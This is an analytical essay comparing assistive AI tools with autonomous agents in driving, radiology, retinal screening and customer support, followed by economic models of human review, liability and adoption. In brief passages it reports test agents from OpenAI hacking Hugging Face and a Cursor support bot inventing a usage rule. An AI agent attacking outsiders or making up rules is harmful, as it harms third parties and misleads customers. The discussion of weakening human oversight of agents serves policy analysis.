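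Google's self-driving project, which began in 2009 and later became Waymo, originally hoped to reach the market quickly with a partly automated car. The plan, around 2012, was for the car to drive itself on highways and hand control back in difficult situations. Dave (2017), in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, reports that test users napped, put on makeup and fiddled with their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. A couple of days after the napping incident, according to CleanTechnica (2017), the company decided to work only on cars that would never need a human to intervene. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness".

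Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1948, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a dial for occasional double jumps of its hand and found that they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Better automation can make the problem worse because it gives the supervisor less to do. Suppose a system fails once every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 1% of the failures. If an improved system fails once every 10,000 miles, but a bored driver now misses 20% of the failures, missed failures per mile double. The problem goes away only when the system is reliable enough to need no supervisor.

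### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. FutureSearch puts its paid rides at 250,000 a week in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. By September 2026 the service covered 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company's official figure in November was still "more than half a million" trips a week, although its cars were driving about 6 million miles a week by then, up from 3.9 million in the second quarter.

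Waymo completed a record 1.53 million rides in California in September, but 47.9% of its miles there from July to September had no rider aboard, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The fleet may have grown faster than demand, or Waymo may have been using the cars to prepare for new areas.

Robotaxis still need some human help. Over the same three months, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times over 33.3 million miles, or about four times for every 100 rides. If the cars average 15 miles an hour and each incident takes five minutes of someone's time, that is about 13,500 hours of help for 2.2 million hours of driving. An hour of human attention then supports about 165 hours of driving, compared with one hour in a supervised car. This estimate leaves out the staff who clean, charge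 and recover the cars, and the time remote staff spend waiting for the next call.

Autonomy also seems to improve safety. Waymo compares its record over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the crash rate of average human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone (about 183, compared with 1,024 expected at the human rate) and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death (about 3, compared with 58). Waymo did the analysis itself, but other researchers can check the crash reports it used. The human benchmark covers only surface streets.

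To measure what autonomy adds to assistance, Waymo's cars should be compared with cars that have the best driver assistance, not with average drivers, many of whom drive older cars without automatic braking. Suppose the best assistance halved all injury crashes, which is probably an overestimate because the IIHS figure covers only rear-end crashes. It would then prevent 512 of the 841 crashes that Waymo's cars avoided, or about 61%. Assistive tools could therefore provide most of the safety benefit in driving but none of the labour saving.

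Waymo's record on freeways is worse. It began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles. Freeway rides resumed in late July. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways starting 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every other city too.

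Waymo also appears to lose money, though its owner, Alphabet, reports its results together with those of other ventures. Joshua Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026) reports that this division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Removing the driver saves a large cost on each ride but has taken many years of development spending. The valuation suggests that investors expect the saving to be worth much more eventually.

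Drivers may lose some of what Waymo and its passengers gain. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles had worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Other changes in the market could also have contributed.

### Tesla's step-by-step route

Tesla took the route that Google abandoned. It sells a supervised system, Full Self-Driving, to ordinary car owners, trains the software on data from their cars, and hopes to improve it until nobody has to watch it. Its taxis in Austin seemed to be running without supervisors by August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

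The driverless part of Tesla's business is still small. Lambert (2026) put the robotaxi fleet at about two dozen cars in August (*Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week*). In early September, Tesla announced that its taxis had driven 1 million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Waymo was covering that distance about every three days in California alone. Tesla now aims to let customers' own cars drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, but only within its robotaxi zones (Lambert, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

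Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls trying to turn driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit". It argues that a system matures only when it alone is responsible for driving, because human supervisors handle situations that it would otherwise have to handle itself. Waymo competes with Tesla, whose slow progress may have another cause. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Still, Tesla has sold driver assistance for a decade and is well behind Waymo, which refused to sell it.

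### Radiologists with AI predictions

In medical imaging, assistive tools came long before autonomous ones. In 1998, American regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and most American clinics eventually used it. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared mammograms read with and without such software and found that it did not make radiologists more accurate.

Better algorithms did not automatically solve this problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) asked professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy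 on average, and they took slightly longer over each case. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did help.

The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The researchers attribute the problem to radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and treating the two as independent evidence although both came from the same image.

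An example with invented numbers shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four. The chance rises to 31%. If the AI flags the patient because of the same shadow, its flag adds no information, and the chance stays at 31%. A radiologist who treats the flag as new evidence of equal strength multiplies the odds by four again and gets 64%.

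Given these mistakes, the researchers calculate that cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. When assistance adds nothing, autonomy becomes more attractive, at least for cases where the AI is confident.

Radiologists can also trust AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, some deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Requiring a person to approve every result is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, much like requiring a driver to watch the road.

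A Swedish trial (Lång et al., 2023) shows that redesigning the work can save labour without removing the doctor. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, AI scored each mammogram for risk, and only those with the highest score went to two readers, while the rest went to one. In the first results, covering about 80,000 women, this cut the number of readings by 44%, and the rate of cancers found rose from 5.1 to 6.1 per 1,000 women. Removing radiologists altogether would save the remaining 56%, so assistance delivers nearly half of the possible labour saving here. The same saving isn't available in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

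### Retinal screening without a doctor

Some medical AI works without a specialist. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which screens for eye damage caused by diabetes. Clinic staff photograph the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. In the trial that led to its authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) found that it detected 87% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

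If 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software finds 87 of them and wrongly refers 84 healthy people. A specialist then examines 171 people instead of 1,000. The specialist corrects the false alarms, and the next annual test gives clinics another chance to find the 13 missed cases. Both safeguards make errors less harmful than in an emergency scan.

For many patients, the alternative to autonomous screening is no screening. Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with young people with diabetes. All those offered the autonomous test during a clinic visit completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those the clinic referred to a specialist. An assistive tool for eye specialists would not have helped the patients who never went to see one. The marginal value of autonomy is high here because specialists are scarce or inconvenient to reach.

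Clinics have nevertheless been slow to adopt it. Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large database of American insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for this kind of test in the five years after the first product's approval, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. Autonomous reading of other images is even rarer. The Lithuanian company Oxipit received European approval in 2022 for software that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist and leaves the rest to people.

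### Demand for radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or ten years. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that American training programmes instead offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, and vacancies were at a record high. By then American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology.

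One reason is that radiologists do more than read images. In a study Mousa cites, interpretation took 36% of their time and the rest went to work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Doubling the speed of interpretation with software would let a radiologist handle 22% more cases, and automating it entirely would allow 56% more. Cheaper or faster scans may also lead doctors to order more of them, which would raise demand for the remaining human work. High demand for radiologists is therefore compatible with useful AI, though it also reflects an ageing population and rules that require a doctor's signature.

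### Customer support

Assistance works better in customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied more than 5,000 support workers at a software company that was gradually introducing an AI tool. The tool read each chat as it happened and suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. It had learned from past conversations which replies tended to resolve problems. On average, workers with the tool resolved 14% more issues per hour.

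Novices and less skilled workers gained 34%, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with six months' experience who didn't, apparently because the tool passed on the best workers' habits. Customers were also more polite and less likely to ask for a manager.

Simple forms of autonomy, such as telephone menus and scripted chatbots, were common in customer support long before this tool existed. Language models made automated support much more capable. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's models had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which Klarna equated to the work of 700 full-time employees.

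If an assistive tool raises output per hour by 14%, a company can handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours. An agent that takes two thirds of the chats saves 67% of the hours if all chats take equally long, or 50% if the remaining chats take twice as long as the automated ones. In the second case, giving the remaining staff the assistive tool brings the total saving to 56%. By this rough calculation, the tool alone provides about a fifth of the possible labour saving.

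Some companies went too far in automating customer support. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. The same year, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks and apologised. The bank's union said that calls had been increasing.

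These companies reversed staff cuts but kept using autonomous agents. In November 2025 Klarna said its assistant was doing the work of 853 employees, more than before the reversal. Salesforce, a software company, reported in 2025 that it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 using its own AI agents. Both companies had reasons to advertise their success, since Klarna was courting investors and Salesforce sells the agents. But the usual result seems to be that agents handle routine requests and people handle the rest.

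### When a person with AI beats the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, AI, and people with AI did the same task. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

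Combining people and AI improved on people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at choosing between options than at creating things such as text or images, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

A person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72% of questions, and they disagree on 26%. If the person settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair gets 85% right. To beat the AI, the person must settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, the person must settle more than 96% of them correctly.

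Most of the experiments used AI that is now obsolete, but later studies with language models found much the same pattern in diagnosis. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a later experiment on treatment decisions, by some of the same researchers, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points, to about the level of the model alone.

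People without medical training did even worse with AI's help. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. The models identified relevant conditions in about 95% of cases when given the full description. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, partly because they left out important details.

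Stronger models therefore tend to weaken the argument for a human reviewer on well-defined questions. But these experiments may understate what people add to real work. A written case already contains the relevant facts, which a doctor would normally gather by talking to and examining the patient. Average scores also treat all mistakes as equal, but a reviewer who lowers the average slightly may still be worth having if they prevent the worst mistakes.

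### Why the sectors differ

| | Driving | Radiology | Retinal screening | Customer support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time that assistance saves | None | Little, except where two people read each scan | Little for patients who can't reach a specialist | About 12% |
| Cost of checking AI's work | As much as driving | Nearly as much as reading the scan | Low, since specialists see only referrals | A few seconds per reply |
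| Harm from an error | Can kill within seconds | Can delay treatment of a serious disease | Usually correctable at the next test | Usually small |
| Who answers for AI that works alone | The company operating it | Hospital or maker, often unclear | The maker, for IDx-DR | The company using it |

Autonomy in driving mainly saves human attention, so almost all of the economic gain depends on removing the driver. In customer support, an assistive tool can save a worker's time, but an agent saves far more because most requests are routine. Radiologists spend most of their time on work other than reading images, which limits the gain from autonomy however good the software is.

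The more harm an error does, the more reliable the AI has to be before a company can collect that gain. Suppose an agent saves $5 on a support chat and a wrong answer costs $50. The company gains as long as the agent's error rate is less than 10 percentage points above a person's. If a driverless taxi saves $10 on a ride and a fatal crash costs $10 million, the company can tolerate at most one extra fatal crash per million rides. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai's point that physical AI can't start over after a mistake.

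Errors by autonomous systems can also occur in many places at once. A bad human driver endangers the people nearby, but a fault in Waymo's software affects thousands of cars, which is why mistakes in construction zones ended the company's freeway service everywhere. The problem is milder for support agents. In 2025 a support bot at the coding company Cursor made up a rule against using the product on several devices, and some customers cancelled their subscriptions before the company could correct the error.

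Liability can push companies toward assistance or toward autonomy. A company that sells supervised driving can leave much of the liability with its customers. According to Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026), Tesla's drivers remain legally responsible for their cars. In 2025, however, a Florida jury found Tesla one third responsible for a fatal crash involving its driver assistance. A company that removes the driver loses that protection. Under California's new rules, police can cite the company that owns a driverless car for its traffic violations, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

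In medicine, too, a radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it, and Mousa notes that some malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR dealt with this by accepting liability for the software's performance, so a clinic that buys it does not take on that risk.

In customer support, the company is responsible whether a person or a chatbot answers the customer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the award was about 800 Canadian dollars, far less than a large company can save by automating most of its chats.

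## When good assistance weakens the case for autonomy

A company that stops having people review an AI agent's work saves the cost of review but lets through errors the reviewers would have caught. Stopping the review is worthwhile if the saving is larger than the expected cost of those errors.

Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and takes ten minutes to check a task unaided, so each check costs $10. With an assistive tool that points to the evidence behind the agent's answer, the check takes two minutes and costs $2. Without a reviewer, an extra 1% of tasks go wrong and each error costs $500, so the expected cost is $5 a task. Removing reviewers would therefore save a company $5 a task if they work unaided, but lose it $3 a task if they use the tool.

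*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the general rule. Review is worth its cost when

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

where *q* is the probability that the agent's output is right, *r* is the share of outputs still wrong after review, *c* is the cost of a check and *L* is the cost of an error. If *r* is 0.5%, unaided review is worthwhile only while the agent is right less than 97.5% of the time. Assisted review remains worthwhile until the agent is right 99.1% of the time. The agent in the example, which is right 98.5% of the time, falls between the two.

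### How far tools can cut the cost of checking

*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, measures how much of a tool's output people need to review. When the output included no indication of confidence, reviewers had no basis for skipping anything. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, they needed to check only 49% of the output, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. At $10 a check, that would cut the average review cost to $4.90 a task. Having the tool verify its own work lowered the share only to 44% and pushed errors over the limit.

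People also seem to check AI output more when checking is easy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more with the output when verifying it took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious. Nearly all of this evidence predates today's long-running agents.

A small change in cost could greatly affect how much gets reviewed. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that reviewed AI-written drafts and was told how common errors were. In almost every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the point where the costs balanced. Companies may shift more gradually, since different tasks have different break-even points.

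Companies can also review some outputs and release others unchecked. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method in which experts grade the AI's answers on pilot tasks, and their grades determine which later answers can go out unchecked. Experts do the tasks for which the AI produces no acceptable answer. With the costs above, a company would release answers without review if they were at least 97.5% likely to be right and its reviewers worked unaided. If the reviewers had the tool, the threshold would rise to 99.1%. Better assistance therefore reduces the amount of unchecked work but does not eliminate it.

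### Harm to outsiders

The $5 covers all the harm from extra errors, whoever suffers it. If four fifths of the harm falls on outsiders, the company counts only $1 and drops even the $2 check. It gains $1 a task, while society loses $3. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, so part of the harm from the test fell on an outsider.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that this problem will grow as the cost of AI's work falls faster than the cost of human checking. Each company can then profit from releasing unverified work while the risks build up for everyone else. The paper's remedies include liability rules that make companies pay for the resulting harm, and tools that summarise an agent's behaviour in a form experts can check.

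Those two remedies work best together. In the example, the company would keep the $2 check only if courts made it pay for at least a quarter of the harm to outsiders. But liability alone would not get it to keep the unaided reviewer, because even a company that paid the full $5 would not spend $10 to avoid it, and society would not want it to.

Liability is also slow and uncertain. *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Tawil, 2026), lists unresolved questions about who is liable for AI's errors among the obstacles to adoption. California sued OpenAI four months after the July attack and is seeking repayment of losses and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No company can pay for more damage than it is worth, which weakens liability most for the largest disasters.

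### Scarce reviewers and better agents

If reviewers are scarce, each check also delays other work. *Queue & AI* (2026) treats this delay as an additional cost of review. Suppose a task earns a company $6 before subtracting the cost of checks or extra errors, which leaves $4 if the task is reviewed and $1 if it isn't. If reviewers can handle 100 tasks a day but customers want 300, the company earns $400 a day by turning the other 200 away, or $600 by doing them without review.

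Hiring enough reviewers for all 300 would earn $1,200, so this pressure lasts only while reviewers are hard to find or train. Poor planning can also cause the shortage. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) notes that companies often budget for AI licences before budgeting for the capacity to verify the results. The assistive tool also eases the shortage, since a reviewer who needs two minutes per task instead of ten can check 30 an hour instead of six.

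More reliable agents reduce the $5 expected harm. Once the extra error rate falls below 0.4%, the expected harm is less than the $2 cost of assisted review, so the company drops the assisted reviewer as well. Review could also get cheaper, but a person still needs some time to read and understand the result.

This may happen slowly in high-stakes work. Tawil cites findings by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that nearly two years of rapid progress in capability, up to late 2025, brought only modest gains in reliability. Newer models may have done better, but companies also give better agents more important tasks. If an error costs $5,000, even an extra error rate of 0.2% costs $10 a task on average.

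### The value of waiting to learn

When assistive tools work well, autonomy has less benefit to add, and liability discourages companies from taking risks for the remaining benefit. Waiting to deploy autonomous agents also gives society time to learn how dangerous they are.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the value of waiting. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. In the main example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. It would cause damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the technology, and half of those sectors would be unable to switch back.

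Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years. The best policy is therefore gradual adoption, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do least harm. The old technology grows at 2% a year. If the new one grows at 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years, and if it grows at 3.8%, almost 60. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology would do more damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters less.

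Acemoglu and Lensman's model can be applied to the choice between tools and agents, a comparison they don't make, by treating assistive tools as the old technology and agents as the new one. With agents growing at 2.6%, adoption should start in about year 18 and finish in about year 43. If better tools raise the old technology's growth by 0.2 percentage points, the same as the extra growth in Sytsma's tool economy, adoption should start in about year 24 and finish in about year 49. Better tools delay adoption in the model because they reduce what is lost by waiting.

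Companies adopt too fast in the model because they count only part of the damage. In the paper's illustration, a sector that would do damage worth four times its output counts only half of that damage. With the original growth rates, companies would finish adopting in about year 31 instead of year 43. A tax on each sector for the expected damage it ignores would correct this. A single tax rate for every sector might not, because the companies that endanger others most may have little to lose themselves. Governments could instead bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk looks low enough.

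This argument assumes that society can learn about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms become visible only when people use the technology. In Gans's two-period model, suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and might do damage of 4, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. With no chance to learn, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of damage is below 25%. That threshold rises to 39% if full use reveals any damage and society can then stop. If society can't stop, immediate full adoption is best only if the probability is below 15%.

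Assistive use can reveal some harms of agents, such as common mistakes, but probably not those that arise only when nobody is supervising. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that regulators choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. A trial lets regulators learn about the system without full adoption, provided the agents can't escape it.

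### Competition between companies and between states

Competition makes even small savings matter. A company that drops the $2 check and pays for only $1 of the harm can charge $1 less per task than a rival that keeps the check. The rival then loses business unless customers value the check or the law requires it.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call choosing between tools and agents a "false choice". They founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training agents. They accept that AI will mainly assist people in the short run, because its abilities are limited, but expect agents that fully replace workers to be far more competitive later. A person using a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms unattended. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete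 tools. Barnett and colleagues add that any country that refused to adopt AI would quickly fall far behind.

Their evidence is mostly historical. Inventors often arrive at the same technology independently. For example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Countries have restricted nuclear power, which has close substitutes, but many built nuclear weapons, which have no close substitutes.

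The nuclear comparison also supports the case for assistance. If a technology is easier to restrict when something else works nearly as well, better assistive tools should make agents easier to restrict. These tools are a poor substitute for agents when there are too few people to do the work, as in the room-cleaning example, but a much closer one when a person can check the work quickly. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could build them. Simultaneous invention shows that discoveries are hard to prevent, but not that companies must deploy them without review. Barnett and colleagues also concede that regulation can delay a technology, which might give people enough time to make agents safer.

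A race is harder to slow when everyone would suffer from the same disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. If either causes a catastrophe, both suffer it, so waiting offers no protection from a rival's mistake, and the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision whether to wait.

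A simplified example shows how assistance might change this race. Suppose the winner's prize is worth 100, and deployment carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would lower each rival's payoff by 500. Deploying first is worth 50 on average, and waiting while the other deploys is worth −50. If both wait, each gets nothing, so each prefers to deploy. Now suppose assistive tools earn each rival 60 as long as neither deploys. Each then does better if both wait than by deploying first, which is worth only 50, but a rival that expects the other to deploy will still try to deploy first. Good tools make waiting more attractive, but each side still needs a reason to trust that the other will wait too.

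Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize. Both would need enforcement, which is difficult when the rivals are states.

### Work that people cannot review in time or at all

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to check them first. If a security system has to block an attack within seconds, a two-minute review comes too late, even if it takes little work. People can set the system's limits beforehand and examine its decisions afterwards, but they can't approve each one before it takes effect.

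Other work is too long or difficult to check affordably. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this the "Runaway Risk Zone", where work is cheap to automate but expensive to verify. Suppose checking a large research project costs $50,000 unaided and $10,000 with a good tool. If review prevents errors in 1% of projects, even the $10,000 check is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $1 million.

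Using one AI to check another may not solve the problem, because similar models can miss the same errors. A person who relies on such a checker may work faster mainly because their review has become worse. In the original example, an assisted check that caught fewer than 40% of the extra errors would not be worth even its $2 cost.

### Customers and developers have different reasons to want autonomy

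Customers want autonomy mainly to save money and time. Tawil notes that agents can work around the clock and require no healthcare or payroll taxes, and that top professionals in fields like law often bill more than $1,000 an hour. At that rate, a two-minute check costs at least $33. If the check prevents errors in 1% of tasks, it saves money only when an error costs more than about $3,300. The check is therefore easier to justify for a major lawsuit than for a routine letter.

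AI developers have an incentive to build autonomous agents, which could earn them more than assistive tools. Suppose a company employs 100 people, and a tool lets 80 of them do the same work. The company would pay at most 20 salaries for the tool, but up to 100 for agents that replaced everyone. Mechanize, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, announced that its products would "enable the full automation of the economy". Developers may earn much less than the wages they replace, however. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that competition will push the price of work that AI can do towards the cost of computing, and that the profits will go to those who can verify the results and take on liability for them.

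Developers also want agents for their own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, analyses the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On his reading, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and it claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Companies tend to list every serious risk in such filings, so the claim may be stronger than what Anthropic's managers privately believe.

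Better assistive products would do little to weaken a developer's motive to build research agents, because the developer can use them internally even if no customer wants them. To weaken that motive, assistive tools would have to make human researchers nearly as fast as a rival's agents. Taxes and liability rules that apply only when a company sells an agent would not cover internal use either.

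## How assistance can prepare the way for autonomy

Assistive tools leave less benefit for agents to add, but using them can also make agents easier to build and accept. This could happen in six ways. Records of assisted work become training data. Connections and permissions that companies set up for assistants also serve agents. Users come to trust AI, and their payments for tools help finance agents. Companies reorganise work into pieces that are easy to delegate and check. People lose the skills they would need to supervise. There is good evidence for some of these mechanisms but little for others.

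### From augmentation to automation and back

Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, argue that companies can't choose between augmentation and automation once and for all, because each leads to the other. A company can immediately automate a routine task such as processing expense claims, because someone can write down the rules. Experts often can't state the rules behind harder judgements, so they work alongside a machine-learning system and correct its output. If their corrections make the system reliable enough, the company can automate those judgements too.

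Personnel managers at JP Morgan Chase spent a year working with an AI system to find out what predicts a candidate's job performance and to remove biased predictors. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates. Master perfumers at the fragrance company Symrise spent two years confirming, rejecting and adding to patterns that an AI system had found in a database of 1.7 million fragrances. The system now proposes new formulas by itself.

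Automation then led to more augmentation at Symrise. The perfumers now work with the system on two neighbouring tasks: they set the customer's requirements and refine the chosen formula, which can take hundreds of rounds. Automated models also go out of date. If a bank starts to need data scientists, its managers can no longer tell from records of past employees who will do well, and they have to help rebuild the model.

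Raisch and Krakowski picked these two cases as illustrations, so the cases can't show how often assistance ends in automation. In both, people still choose among the candidates or formulas the system suggests, so the automation is only partial. Raisch and Krakowski did not expect machines to take over management completely, partly because each machine could do only the task it was trained for. General-purpose models have weakened that reason since 2021, but not their other point that someone has to set the objectives and take responsibility.

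### Training data and connections

In both cases, experts' corrections helped to automate part of the experts' own work. Software companies collect similar data on a much larger scale. In 2025 Cursor described how it retrains its autocomplete model on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But this improved an assistive tool, and a model probably learns little about running a long project alone from a record of which lines a programmer accepted.

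Records of whole coding sessions are more useful for building agents. In 2025 Anthropic began training on the chats and coding sessions of consumers who allow it, but it excluded business customers, whose work may be the most valuable to learn from. Having a lot of data is also not enough, as Tesla has collected data from supervised cars for years and is still well behind Waymo.

Connections built for assistants can serve agents with little change. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI assistants to files and business software, and agents now use the same links. Perplexity's products gained wider access to users' tools and accounts at each step from search engine to browser assistant to agent, according to *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*.

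Such access seems to matter for adoption. Johnston and colleagues argue that the model's ability isn't the only factor, because Codex use varies enormously between groups with the same model available. They attribute this variation partly to differences in access to files and systems. They did not compare companies that had already connected an assistant with companies that hadn't, so the size of this effect is unknown. Companies can also limit the effect by letting an assistant read records but not change them.

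### Trust and a different kind of oversight

The best evidence on trust comes from Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code. Its longest runs nearly doubled in about three months, to over 45 minutes, and users with around 750 sessions turned on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users.

The median run stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January as many new users arrived. The experienced users are also unusual. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February report had averaged about five a day, and may have been keen to delegate from the start.

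Experienced users let the agent take more actions without prior approval, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. About a third of interruptions supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that these users are following the work, unlike the test drivers who napped in Google's cars. The agent also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

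The evidence therefore suggests that users oversee agents differently, checking fewer individual actions. It is unknown whether this works as well, because Anthropic did not measure how many errors users caught. An interruption may also come too late if an action can't be undone. Only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's service for software developers appeared irreversible. But people were involved in at most 67% of actions on the most complex tasks there, where mistakes may be hardest to spot, compared with 87% on the simplest.

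Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. About 30% of sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge succeeded with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15% of novices' sessions. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which may exaggerate the link between them. Still, the people best able to supervise an agent seem to be the ones who delegate most to it.

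### Revenue and reorganised work

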